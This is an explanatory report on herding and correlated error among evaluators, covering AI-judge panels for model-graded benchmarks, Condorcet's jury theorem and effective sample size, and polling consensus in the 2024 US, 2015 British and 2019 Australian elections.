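# Herding and correlated error among AI evaluators and model-graded benchmarks

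## Why agreement among evaluators can mislead

In AI research, an evaluator is any person, program, organisation or AI model that scores an AI system. Large language models (LLMs) now do much of this work. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and a model in that role is an AI judge. *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025) describes AI judges as flexible, cheap and already widely used to test summarisation, dialogue and text generation, though how well they agree with human graders varies greatly from task to task. Since any one judge can be wrong, people who run evaluations often consult several and are reassured when the verdicts match. But matching verdicts may mean either that the judges are right or that they have all made the same mistake, and someone who sees only the verdicts cannot tell which.

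*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for judges of the Polish National Appeal Chamber, under the same conditions as the human candidates. The real examining committee and an AI judge both marked the answers. An AI judge of this kind compares each answer with a reference answer, the text that counts as correct. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to many models in this way. If several AI judges had marked every exam and decided by majority, they would have formed a panel.

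Reference answers can come from a model instead of a person. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) distinguishes models that grade other models' output from models that label ordinary text, and notes that researchers sometimes use these labels as the standard for scoring other models. The reference labels may then contain the same mistakes as the grades.

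Panels are sometimes worth using. In *GradeLegal* (2026), a study of German law exams, groups of openly available models graded better than their best single member when all the models had the same prompt, and came closer to the strongest closed model. Whether a panel helps depends on why its members agree and disagree.

### Four reasons to agree

Competent evaluators will pass a plainly correct answer without consulting each other, but agreement among evaluators is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined cases in which experts estimated quantities whose true values later became known, and concluded that agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel performed. The experts were people giving numerical estimates, so the result does not carry over directly to models casting votes, but it counts against treating consensus as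 evidence in itself.

An evaluator herds when it adjusts or withholds its own result because of what others have reported. A marker who raises a grade from 55 to 60 after seeing a colleague's 62 is herding, and so is a pollster who shelves a survey because its result looks odd beside everyone else's. Critics suspected pollsters of doing this in the US swing states in 2024. Herding cannot occur in a panel where each model grades without seeing the other verdicts.

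Judges that do not influence each other can still make correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are statistically independent whenever voters do not influence each other. Voters who never meet may still have heard the same witness, learned the same concepts and applied the same method. They all tend to be right if the witness is honest and wrong if the witness lies convincingly, so one voter's error makes another's more likely even when nobody copies. For AI judges, the obvious candidates for similar data, tools or assumptions are overlapping training text and a common grading prompt.

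Psychologists have also studied correlation among human experts. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models the correlation between two judges mathematically and identifies a central factor: how strongly the pieces of information available to them correlate with one another. In one example, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year. Each had the same five pieces of information, and the average correlation between two forecasters was 0.60. This figure doesn't show how correlated their errors were, because forecasts that all follow a real rise in sales will correlate even if their errors are unrelated.

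Shared difficulty is the cause of correlated error that people most easily confuse with the others. Suppose every judge is right 90% of the time on the easy half of a test and 46% of the time on the hard half, or 68% overall. If errors fell at random across the test, two judges would both be wrong on about 10% of the questions (0.32 × 0.32). Instead, they are both wrong on about 15%, even without copying each other or sharing a method, because their errors are concentrated in the hard half.

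Whether 15% looks suspicious depends on the independence baseline, the model of how often evaluators would agree if nothing but the stated factors linked them. A baseline that includes only each judge's overall accuracy predicts 10%, but adding difficulty raises the prediction to 15%, which leaves no excess to explain. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independent opinion, and which one applies depends on how people interact and what evidence they perceive in common. A claim that some judges "are not independent" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a baseline.

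### What averaging removes

Statisticians split an evaluator's expected squared error into the square of its bias plus its variance. Bias is the average error, or how much too generous or too harsh the evaluator is over many answers. Variance measures how widely its errors scatter around that average.

If nine markers each give six marks too many on average, and their individual marks also vary independently with a standard deviation of six, a single marker has an expected squared error of 36 + 36 = 72. Averaging the nine divides the variance by nine but leaves the bias unchanged, so the panel's expected squared error is 36 + 4 = 40. With a thousand such markers, it would still be slightly more than 36. The textbook chapter *Random Forests*, on a prediction method that averages many decision trees, likewise explains that the average has the same bias as any one tree, so all the improvement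 has to come from lower variance.

Averaging helps, then, because one marker's accidental harshness offsets another's accidental generosity. It removes only the error that the markers do not share.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Marquis de Condorcet proved the classic result for votes rather than marks. Suppose a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same probability p, greater than one half, of being right. Then the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes in a very large group is close to p and therefore above one half.

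If nine judges are each right 68% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 87% of the time. The binomial probabilities are 19.2% for exactly five correct judges, 27.2% for six, 24.8% for seven, 13.2% for eight and 3.1% for all nine, which add up to 87.48% before rounding. With three such judges, the majority would be right 76% of the time, and with twenty-five, about 97%.

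Agreement is strong evidence when judges make errors independently. If nine independent judges are each correct on 68% of questions, they are all right on 3.1% of the questions and all wrong on fewer than one in 25,000, so a unanimous verdict is correct about 99.9% of the time. If the nine are exact copies of one judge, they are unanimous on every question and correct on only 68%, but a unanimous vote looks the same in both cases.

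Partial copying does nearly as much damage as full copying. *Jury Theorems* mentions a classical model in which each of the other judges copies an "opinion leader" with some probability. If that probability is one half and every judge is right 68% of the time, the majority of nine is right about 71% of the time, so most of the gain over a single judge is lost.

Shared difficulty can even make larger panels less accurate. On the test with an easy and a hard half, a majority vote is right about 71% of the time with three judges and about 70% with nine. Accuracy approaches 50% as the panel grows, because the majority becomes nearly certain to be right on the easy half and wrong on the hard half. Each judge is wrong slightly more often than right on the hard questions, so by Condorcet's reasoning, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. *Jury Theorems* concludes more generally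 from cases like this that a group cannot do better than the evidence its members share, however many members it has.

The theorem also assumes that the judges are equally accurate. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right only 79% of the time, even if their errors are independent. *GradeLegal* compares its panel with the best single grader, which is a harder test than comparing it with the average one.

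### How many judges a panel is worth

Correlation turns the loss of independence into a number. Let k judges each give a score, let every judge's error have variance σ², and let r be the mean correlation between the errors of two judges. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariances of all the pairs, counting each pair in both orders. There are k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances that average rσ², so

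variance of the sum = kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ².

Dividing a sum by k divides its variance by k², which gives

variance of the average = σ²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

An average of m independent judges has variance σ²/m. The effective number of judges is the m that makes the two variances equal:

**effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)**

The effective number of judges is k when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1, since identical judges add no information. For r between 0 and 1, the variance of the average approaches rσ² rather than zero as k grows, so the effective number rises toward a ceiling of 1/r.

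| Mean error correlation r | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

At an error correlation of 0.4, going from nine judges to a hundred adds the equivalent of about a third of an independent judge. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a similar mean correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The correlation is much lower among decision trees. According to *Random Forests*, it is typically 0.05 or lower for trees grown on resampled data, which raises the limit to the equivalent of 20 or more independent trees. The random forest method lowers the correlation further by letting each split in a tree use only a random selection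 of the inputs.

The formula comes from survey sampling. Interviewing fifty people in one village is cheaper than travelling to fifty people scattered across a country, but neighbours resemble each other, so the fifty interviews contain less information. The statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss with the "design effect", the ratio of a survey's actual sampling variance to the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. The foreword to Kish, Groves and Krotki's *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (1975) derives it from the variance of a sum, as above, and arrives at 1 + (n − 1)ρ for n people with an average correlation of ρ. Even a weak correlation therefore causes a large loss when the cluster is large. In one of the monograph's worked examples, clusters of fifty with a correlation of 0.10 have a design effect of 5.9, so fifty interviews provide about as much information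 as eight and a half independent ones.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found the same limit for experts. They studied how precise a decision-maker's knowledge can become after consulting sources with correlated estimation errors, and showed that such sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They wrote that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". As Broomell and Budescu restate the result, J experts with a common correlation ρ are equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent experts, which is Kish's correction in different notation.

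The effective number describes the precision of an average and is only a loose guide to the accuracy of a majority vote. The nine judges who copy an opinion leader half the time have a mean error correlation of about 0.31 and an effective number of 2.6. The nine judges on the test with an easy and a hard half have a lower correlation, 0.22, and a higher effective number, 3.2, but their majority is right slightly less often (70% against 71%). Both panels fall short of the 76% that three independent judges would reach. Panels with the same mean correlation can also differ in how often all their members fail together, which an average over pairs does not capture.

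The formula does not detect a constant bias shared by all the markers. Correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together around their own averages, so adding a constant to every error leaves it unchanged. The nine markers who each give six marks too many have an error correlation of zero and an effective number of nine, but their average is still six marks too high. Broomell and Budescu note in a footnote that their model assumes unbiased judges. If the excess varies from script to script, for example because all the markers reward length, part of it will show up as correlation, provided the reference marks do not reward length too. If they do, the measurement misses the markers' shared error, and the panel looks both accurate and independent.

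## The 2024 US swing-state polls: copying or shared methods

On 1 November 2024, four days before the US presidential election, Nate Silver, who runs the forecasting site Silver Bulletin, accused pollsters of herding. Many polls showed Kamala Harris and Donald Trump almost level in the seven swing states likely to decide the election. Silver argued that honestly reported polls would have varied more, even in a close race. Other analysts replied that pollsters could have produced the same pattern without looking at each other's results if they processed their data in similar ways. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, later tested the accusation, partly using raw data from polling firms.

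### Silver's calculation

Silver's database held 249 polls with at least some October interviews in the seven swing states. In 193 of them (78%), the candidates were within 2.5 points of each other, a count that emptywheel's *Male Pollsters Shocked — Shocked!! — When a Woman Pollster Discovers Women Voters* quotes from his article.

Chance alone should scatter polls more widely than that. The median poll in these states had 800 respondents. In a tied race, the margin between the candidates in a poll of 800 randomly chosen voters has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so only 52% of such polls would come within 2.5 points of a tie. Silver estimated that this chance rose with sample size, from about 40% for the smallest poll, with 400 respondents, to almost 95% for the largest, with 5,686. Overall, he expected 55% of the polls to fall within that range, or about 137 instead of the actual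 193.

Silver calculated the odds with the binomial distribution, treating the 249 polls as independent, each with a 55% chance of being close. Under those assumptions, the chance of at least 193 close polls was 1 in 9.5 trillion. Wisconsin was the most extreme state, with 33 close polls out of 36 and odds of 1 in 2.8 million. Hot Air's *Nate Silver pollsters are rigging their numbers* (2024) quotes these passages at length.

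The calculation assumes that the polls were independent, that each was a simple random sample of voters, and that every state was exactly tied. Silver pointed out that the assumption of a tie favours the pollsters, because a real lead for either candidate would move polls out of the near-tie range. A tiny probability shows only that at least one of the assumptions is false. Copying would violate independence, but modern polls are not simple random samples even when nobody copies. Silver's independence baseline accounted for sample size but not for the adjustments pollsters make to their samples afterwards.

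Silver also argued that pollsters had a motive to herd, since a firm that reports ties cannot be badly embarrassed in a close election, whoever wins. The British firm Redfield & Wilton had just published polls of all seven states, and each candidate got between 47% and 48% in every one. Mark Jones, a political scientist at Rice University, told CJR's *Hanging off the Line* (2024) that there were implausibly few outliers, and partly blamed the sites that grade pollsters on accuracy, including Silver's. *PollWatch 2024, Part XIV* (2024) says a worried firm could adjust its assumptions about who will vote until the result looks normal, or not publish the poll. All this makes herding plausible, but a motive is not evidence that firms acted on it. Prospect's *US election pollsters weren't as far off as people think* (2024) objected that Silver had produced no direct evidence against any pollster.

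### How weighting narrows the spread

Pollsters almost never publish raw counts. They weight each sample to match the electorate they expect. If it contains too many graduates, for example, they count each graduate a little less and everyone else a little more. Weighting makes polls less variable and, with luck, less biased. Sam Wang, who runs the poll aggregator Princeton Election Consortium, made this the main point of his reply to the herding charge, and the economist Justin Wolfers raised the same objection.

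Wang (2024), in *Herding, or judgment?*, simulated 10,000 samples from a tied electorate that was 45% Democratic-leaning, 10% independent and 45% Republican-leaning. The three groups voted for the Democrat with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. The results bunched together once he weighted each sample to the correct group sizes.

The size of the effect can be worked out by hand. In a raw sample, each respondent is in effect a fair coin toss, with variance 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After weighting, the number of Democrats and Republicans who happened to answer no longer matters, and only the uncertainty within each group remains:

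0.45 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.10 × (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.45 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.106.

The standard error shrinks by about a third, to √(0.106 / 0.25) ≈ 0.65 of its original value. With 800 respondents, the standard error of the margin drops from 3.5 points to 2.3, and the expected share of close polls rises from about 52% to 72%. If each of the 249 polls had a 72% chance of being close, the chance of at least 193 close polls would be roughly 1 in 30, which is still a little unusual but far more likely than 1 in 9.5 trillion.

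Prospect gives an extreme example of the idea, an election in Narnia where half the population lives in the north and all vote for the Lion, while the other half lives in the south and all vote for the Witch. A random sample would have the usual margin of error. A pollster who drew half the respondents from each region would get the result exactly right every time, and so would every competitor who did the same.

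Americans' 2020 votes strongly predicted their choices in 2024. According to Prospect, polls that broke down results by 2020 vote agreed that more than 90% of Trump's 2020 voters were staying with him and more than 90% of Joe Biden's had moved to Harris. Pollsters had also become much more likely to weight on past vote or party affiliation. Good Authority's *Pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024* (2024) found that about three-quarters of national polls weighted on one or the other, up from one in four in the closing weeks of 2016.

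Wang's example assumes a tied race, which makes near-ties more likely than they would be in a state where one candidate led. In the last two weeks of the campaign, the average poll of Arizona had Trump ahead by 2.3 points, and with a standard error of 2.3 points only about half of such polls would count as near-ties. The same calculation for all seven states, using their actual polling averages and numbers of polls, gives an expected share of about 66%, well below Silver's 78%. But the result depends heavily on how many voters stay with the party they chose in 2020. If half the electorate voted for Biden in 2020 and half for Trump, 95% of each side votes the same way again, and pollsters weight on past vote, the standard error falls to 1.5 points and the expected share rises to 79%. Both calculations leave out the noise added by correcting a badly skewed sample, where a few respondents count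 for a lot, and the second also leaves out people who did not vote in 2020. Still, a modest change in assumed loyalty can make the excess appear or disappear, so a count of near-ties cannot show whether any pollster copied.

An NBC News analysis, published in NBC10 Boston's *A lot of state poll results show ties* (2024), used a larger set of 321 swing-state polls, averaging 863 respondents each. Nine of the polls (3%) had margins above five points, compared with the 10% or so expected from random sampling in tied races. Weighting as strong as in Wang's example would lower the expected share to about 1%, which is more than enough to account for the missing outliers. The analysis judged shared weighting choices a more likely explanation than deliberate adjustment.

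Weighting explains one detail of the same data less well. The 321 polls included 69 exact ties but only 55 other polls with a margin of one point or less. If margins follow a bell curve centred on zero, one-point leads (in either direction) should outnumber exact ties by about 1.8 to 1 when the standard error is 2.3 points, and by about 1.6 to 1 when it is 1.5. So many exact ties are closer to what one would expect if firms were avoiding naming a leader. This is only suggestive, but the tests that AAPOR went on to run would probably miss such behaviour, because turning a one-point lead into a tie hardly changes the overall spread.

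### AAPOR's tests

AAPOR's task force (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues) began its 2025 review, *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, by measuring how much the polls varied. It took the presidential polls from the final two weeks in swing states with at least five polls, subtracted each state's average margin from the margin in each of its polls, and calculated the standard deviation of the differences. This was 2.3 points in 2024, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. The drop was particularly clear in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, and comparing polls taken at similar times throughout the 2024 campaign gave similar reductions.

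Silver was right that the polls were unusually close together. The 2016 figure matches what simple random samples of 800 would produce in a tied race, and the 2024 figure happens to match Wang's weighted example. But real polls also differ because firms find their respondents in different ways and make different guesses about turnout. NBC10 Boston notes that reasonable weighting decisions can move a single poll's margin by up to eight points. A spread as low as 2.3 therefore implies that firms were making similar decisions as well as benefiting from weighting. The standard deviation measures the narrowing but can't identify its cause, because copying and similar methods both reduce it.

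The second test used timing, because a pollster can copy only what others have already published. Pasek and colleagues measured how far each poll was from the average of other polls in the seven days before its release, and from the average in the seven days after. A herding firm's results should be closer to the earlier polls than to the later ones. Overall, the two distances were statistically indistinguishable. When the task force examined firms one at a time, only one had results significantly closer to the earlier polls. Adjusting for each firm's usual lean towards one party did not change the findings.

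Anyone who tests a few dozen firms for herding at the usual 5% level should expect to flag one or two by chance, so one flagged firm is weak evidence even against that firm.

The overall result is also weaker evidence against herding than it appears. Suppose opinion is steady, ten polls come out each week, and honest polls have a standard error of 3.5 points. If one firm moves every result halfway towards the previous week's average, its polls will typically be 1.8 points from that average and 2.1 points from the following week's. Given enough polls, the test will detect the difference. But if every firm does this, the following week's polls are also pulled towards the current week's, so both distances are typically 1.8 points and the test finds nothing. The test can therefore detect a few herding firms among honest ones, but not herding that is equal across the industry. It would also miss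 firms that all adjusted towards a fixed target, such as the result of the last election.

The third test is more informative because it does not depend on comparing published results with each other. The task force had asked 86 of the most active firms for respondent-level data, and 24 had supplied some. It took 59 samples and replaced the firms' own weights with one standard weighting method, first matching each sample to common demographics and then also to the 2020 vote. Because the method is fixed, nobody applying it can move an outlying result closer to the others. If the reweighted polls agree about as closely as the published versions did, copying is not needed to explain the agreement.

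That is roughly what happened. The figures below cover only the samples that recorded respondents' 2020 votes. The last row also leaves out three samples that had no firm weights.

| Weights applied | Average lean towards Democrats (points) | Spread of errors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| Demographics | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| The firm's own | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Demographics and 2020 vote | 3.4 | 4.1 |

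These spreads are larger than 2.3 because the samples cover many kinds of contest, not just the presidential race in swing states. If firms had been choosing their weights to match their competitors' results, their own versions should have been closer together than those produced with the standard recipe. They were slightly further apart, at 4.8 points against 4.1. Pasek and colleagues concluded that the polls agreed mainly because the firms had converged in their methods, not because of herding.

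I'd-rather-not-say firms are the obvious gap in this evidence.

 

Of the 86 firms that the task force approached, 62 shared no data, and a firm that had doctored its numbers would have had good reason not to share them. The experiment also could not detect a firm that withheld its outliers, because AAPOR studied only released polls. The experiment shows that weighting can bring polls together, but all the samples came from 2024, so weighting's role in the narrowing since 2020 remains an inference. It is a reasonable one, given how many more firms now weight on politics.

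Knowing that a firm used a fixed method also doesn't tell us why it chose that method. Nate Cohn of the *New York Times* wrote in October 2024 that polls had split into two "parallel universes", according to Political Wire's *Polling decision leads to two distinct stories of election* (2024). The split depended almost entirely on whether a pollster weighted on recalled vote, meaning how respondents said they had voted in 2020. Polls that did so showed results much like that year's. Cohn suggested in a comment on *A question for Nate Cohn at the New York Times*, a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, that firms with too many Democrats in their samples were using recalled vote "to bludgeon their results toward plausibility".

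Adopting a weighting variable because the results look wrong falls between copying and shared methods. The firm is adjusting its results towards the last election, but not necessarily towards other firms' polls. It is herding if the results looked wrong because they differed from competitors' numbers, even though the method is respectable. None of AAPOR's three tests can show why the results looked wrong to the firm.

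Weighting on recalled vote can change results substantially without any copying. Another comment on the same post quotes Cohn's figures for the *Times*'s own polls with Siena College, which did not use this method. Harris led those polls by four points in Pennsylvania, one in Michigan and two in Wisconsin. With that weighting, Trump would have led by one point in all three states.

Ann Selzer's final Iowa poll is a more dramatic case. It showed Harris leading by three points in a state that Trump won by 13, so nobody could accuse Selzer of herding. She had not weighted by recalled vote because she considered voters' recollections unreliable. When she later tried it, the same interviews gave Trump a six-point lead, according to the Center for Politics. This routine adjustment would have moved her poll nine points closer to both the other polls and the actual result, though it would still have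 understated Trump's margin by seven points.

### The shared lean towards the Democrats

The polls did well by the usual measure, average error on the margin. Pasek and colleagues put it at 3.3 points for the last two weeks, across all types of contest, compared with 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. State-level presidential polls were the most accurate since 1944. Low error would be expected if better weighting had brought the polls together, but it does not rule out copying, because a firm that moves an unlucky result towards a fairly accurate average will usually make it more accurate. Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* (2025), which came out before AAPOR's review, still attributed part of the low error to herding, and noted that herding can improve individual firms' results while making their average less useful.

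The remaining errors were mostly in one direction. Across all contests, polls overstated the Democrats' margin by an average of 2.7 points, underestimating Republicans for the third presidential election in a row. In the seven swing states, the average error was 2.3 points regardless of direction and 2.0 points towards Harris. The two numbers would be equal if every poll had erred in Harris's favour. The polling average overstated her margin in all seven states, by between 0.6 points in Georgia and 3.3 in Arizona.

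Averaging could do little about this. If the 190 swing-state polls from the last two weeks had been independent and unbiased, with a spread of 2.3 points, their overall average would have had a standard error of less than 0.2 points. It was off by 2.0 points. The root-mean-square error was 2.9 points, so when the squared error is split into bias and variance, as in the previous section, the shared bias accounts for about half of the total (4.0 out of 8.4).

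Pasek and colleagues trace part of the lean to assumptions many firms shared. In most surveys, pollsters assumed the 2024 electorate would be distributed much like the 2020 one, but turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in counties that had backed Biden. They also underestimated how many 2024 voters had sat out 2020, a group that leaned Republican. Weighting on past vote does not help much here, since non-voters have no past vote to weight on. In the reweighting experiment, adding the 2020 vote reduced the lean from 5.1 points to 3.4.

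Swing-state polls were more scattered in 2020 than in 2024, and polls in 2020 were also more biased, but the amount of disagreement did not show the direction of the error in either year. Wang expected a shared error that averaging would not remove. He wrote on election day that he did not know its direction but believed it would favour Harris, who then did worse than the polls suggested. Polls had also erred together in Britain in 2015 and in Australia in 2019.

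For someone reading the polls on 4 November, whether firms had copied each other or merely used similar methods mattered less than the argument suggested, because either way the hundredth poll added little to the first few dozen. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. Rewarding firms for publishing outliers would discourage copying but would not address a shared assumption about turnout. That assumption may be becoming more common. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* explains that since June 2025 Pew has weighted its surveys to match the 2024 presidential result.

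## Britain 2015 and Australia 2019: when a whole industry missed the same way

The 2024 swing-state polls erred towards Harris by about two points. In Britain in 2015 and Australia in 2019, the shared error was roughly three times as large, and the polls failed to show who would win. Polling industry bodies set up an inquiry in each country. The British panel obtained raw data from all nine members of the British Polling Council, but the Australian panel obtained none, so it could conclude much less about herding.

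| | Britain 2015 | Australia 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Final polls | From Labour 2 points ahead to Conservatives 1 ahead | Labor 2 to 4 points ahead |
| Result | Conservatives 6.6 ahead | Liberal–National Coalition 3.0 ahead |
| Error on the lead | 5.6 to 8.6 points | 5 to 7 points |
| Main cause, according to the inquiry | Unrepresentative samples | Unrepresentative samples, inadequately adjusted |
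| Finding on herding | May have contributed | Could not rule it out |

The British column leaves out SurveyMonkey, whose poll appeared only in the *Washington Post*. The Australian figures are for the "two-party-preferred" vote, which transfers minor-party ballots to whichever main party the voter ranked higher.

### Britain: the wrong people in the samples

*Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls* (Sturgis, Baker and colleagues, 2016) compared twelve final polls with the result. Of the eleven polls not by SurveyMonkey, five showed a tie, four had the Conservatives one point ahead, and two had Labour ahead. The same polls measured the smaller parties well, with average errors of 1.0 to 1.4 points for the Liberal Democrats, UKIP and the Greens. SurveyMonkey got the lead almost right, at 34% to 28%, but only because it put both main parties three or four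 points too low.

The panel considered eight possible causes. It reproduced every firm's final estimate from the raw data, which ruled out faulty arithmetic. It put the effect of a late swing at one point or less. When several firms went back to the same respondents after the election and asked how they had voted, the Conservative lead was hardly any closer to the actual result. By contrast, two academic surveys that selected people at random, the British Election Study and British Social Attitudes, found Conservative leads of seven and six points, so the main difference was who had answered.

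Weighting could not correct this. Sturgis, Kuha and colleagues explain in *An assessment of the causes of the errors* that weighting works only if the people a poll reaches in each weighting category vote like the people it misses. In 2015 the two groups voted differently. Among voters aged 45 to 64, for example, the polls showed a much smaller Conservative lead than the academic surveys did.

It is hard to identify the trait that set respondents apart. Three online firms had too few people over 75 and apparently nobody over 90, but this contributed almost nothing to the miss because the Conservatives led by similar margins among the over-74s (21 points) and younger pensioners (22 points). Nearly all the polls also included too many people who had voted in 2010, a sign that they over-represented the politically engaged. The panel doubted that any single missing variable would explain the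 error.

Polls had been nearly as inaccurate before without causing alarm. The average error on the two main parties' shares was 3.3 points in 2015 and 3.1 in 1997, when the polls correctly predicted a Labour landslide.

### Testing the British polls for herding

Sturgis and colleagues used "herding" more broadly than this report has so far. They included choices that make polls vary less than their sample sizes imply, even if the pollster isn't influenced by competitors.

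The panel's first test tracked the spread of the polls over the campaign. Samples grew towards election day, which should narrow the spread even without herding, so the panel multiplied each poll's squared distance from the current average lead by that poll's sample size. With each main party on about a third of the vote, simple random samples would give an average of 0.67. Allowing for the firms' actual weighting categories reduced this to 0.56. The observed figure fell from 0.54 early in the campaign to 0.28 on the day before the election. That is a large drop, but the panel had few polls, and a test of the trend gave a p-value of 0.27, so chance could easily have produced it.

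The 0.56 benchmark is useful because weighting was the non-herding explanation for the close American polls in 2024. Weighting on party cut the variance by more than half in Wang's simulated electorate but by only about 16% in the real British polls, which leaves more of the narrowing to be explained by something else.

Five of the nine firms changed their methods during the campaign. When the panel recalculated the final polls with each firm's original method, the measure of spread rose by less than 10%. It would have had to double to match its level early in the campaign, so the changes in method explain little of the convergence.

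The third test applied one standard set of weights (sex, age, region and 2010 vote) to every final sample. The results ranged from Labour four points ahead to the Conservatives two ahead, a wider range than the firms had published. In AAPOR's similar experiment on the 2024 American polls, standard weights instead brought the polls slightly closer together. The British result would be expected if firms had favoured weights that gave unremarkable leads, but it could also have arisen because each firm chose weights that suited the peculiarities of its own sample. Most of the weights also predated the campaign, so they cannot account for the late narrowing.

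Sturgis and colleagues argued that pollsters could still have herded even though the individual party shares did not converge, because the lead makes the headlines. A pollster who worries about standing out has no reason to prefer 33–33 to 35–35, since both show a tie.

They could not determine the exact cause of the consensus, but concluded that herding may have contributed and that collusion or malpractice was unlikely. Herding does not explain most of the miss, however. Even with standard weights, no firm's sample put the Conservatives more than about two points ahead, so firms that moved towards the average poll would have inherited a bias that was already in the samples.

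A narrowing spread also doesn't always precede a failure. Votamatic's *Pollsters May Be Herding* reported that the average distance of US state polls from the consensus had fallen from 1.5 points to 0.9 during the 2012 campaign. That year's polling averages had the eventual winner ahead in nearly every state.

### Australia: an inquiry without the data

Australian pollsters had an excellent record before 2019. According to The Conversation's *How can Australia reduce the risk of another systemic polling failure*, 25 of 26 final polls from 2007 to 2016 had been right. During the 2019 campaign, polls repeatedly put Labor on about 51% or 52%. Swinburne University's *Our very own great polling disaster* (2019) names the Nobel laureate Brian Schmidt among those who found the similarity suspicious.

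If Labor's true support is 51.5%, a random sample of 1,000 voters will round to 51% or 52% slightly less than half the time. Ten such polls would all do so about once in 1,800 attempts. Like Silver's 2024 calculation, this one doesn't account for weighting, which can narrow the spread. But the Australian firms also interviewed people in very different ways, which would normally widen it. The University of Melbourne's *Newspoll probably wrong since Morrison became PM* lists their methods as online panels, automated calls, and live telephone and face-to-face interviews. It also accuses the other firms of herding towards Newspoll, one of the country's leading polls.

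The inquiry could not test that accusation properly. According to the Statistical Society of Australia's *Inquiry into the Performance of the Opinion Polls* (2020), the panel asked for datasets and detailed descriptions of methods but did not get the access it needed, and one firm, Roy Morgan, refused to cooperate at all. Without raw data, the panel could not repeat the British experiment of reweighting every sample in the same way. It suggested that the firms' methods had led to similar weaknesses in their samples, but it could not rule out herding as a cause of the "uncommon convergence". The Statistical Society describes the question as still a matter of conjecture.

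The panel was more confident about why the polls were wrong. It found that the samples probably contained too many politically engaged and well-educated voters, and that the firms had not corrected for this. Firms with different interviewing methods could all have this problem, because the same kinds of people avoid all of these firms. That explains why the errors went in one direction, but not why the results were so close together.

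The panel also claimed that the skew was long-standing, because 17 of 25 final polls since 2010 had overestimated Labor. Bonham (2020), in *Recent State Election Polling Does Not Skew To Labor*, objected that this count included the 2019 failure itself. Without it, 12 polls overestimated Labor and 7 underestimated it, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. If bad sampling had produced a constant skew, it should also have appeared in state elections. Bonham checked 57 final polls from 15 state elections and found an average lean of 0.2 to 0.4 points towards the Coalition.

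The earlier samples may have been flawed too. Bonham suspected that pollsters had been making the same mistakes all along, but that in 2016 the voters they over-represented had no strong preference between the parties. A shared flaw can go unnoticed for years if it doesn't affect the result. The 2018 Victorian state election was a warning. The polls did worse there than at any other state election Bonham examined, but few people noticed because the expected side won easily.

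### Splitting poll error in two

Famous cases like Britain and Australia give an exaggerated impression of how often polls fail. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Houshmand Shirani-Mehr, David Rothschild, Sharad Goel and Andrew Gelman, 2018) measures how much error polls usually share. It uses 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 American state-level campaigns for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014.

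The typical error (root mean square) on a candidate's share was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what the advertised margins implied. A margin of plus or minus 3.5 points implies a standard error of about 1.75 points. To reflect the actual error, the margin would have needed to be closer to plus or minus seven.

Their model divides each poll's error into a part common to all polls of the same election and a part specific to that poll. The separate part includes ordinary sampling error plus extra scatter from differences in method. The shared part averaged about two points in absolute size. If b is the typical size of the shared part and s that of the separate part, the average of k polls has

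expected squared error = b² + s²/k.

If shared errors follow a bell curve across elections, an average size of two points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5, so b² is 6.25. Squaring the total error of 3.5 points gives 12.25, which leaves 6.0 for s². Averaging twenty polls gives a squared error of 6.25 + 6.0/20 = 6.55, or a typical error of 2.6 points. Twenty independent polls would have a typical error of 0.8 points. By the formula for the effective number of judges, the twenty polls are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones.

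This also addresses a gap in that formula. The shared error is constant within one election, so it does not show up as correlation between polls. It varies across 608 elections, which makes the correlation visible (6.25/12.25, or about 0.51). Measuring it requires many elections with known results. Han, Gelman and Vehtari note that forecasters cannot determine the size of such an error from one campaign's polls alone (*Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, 2026).

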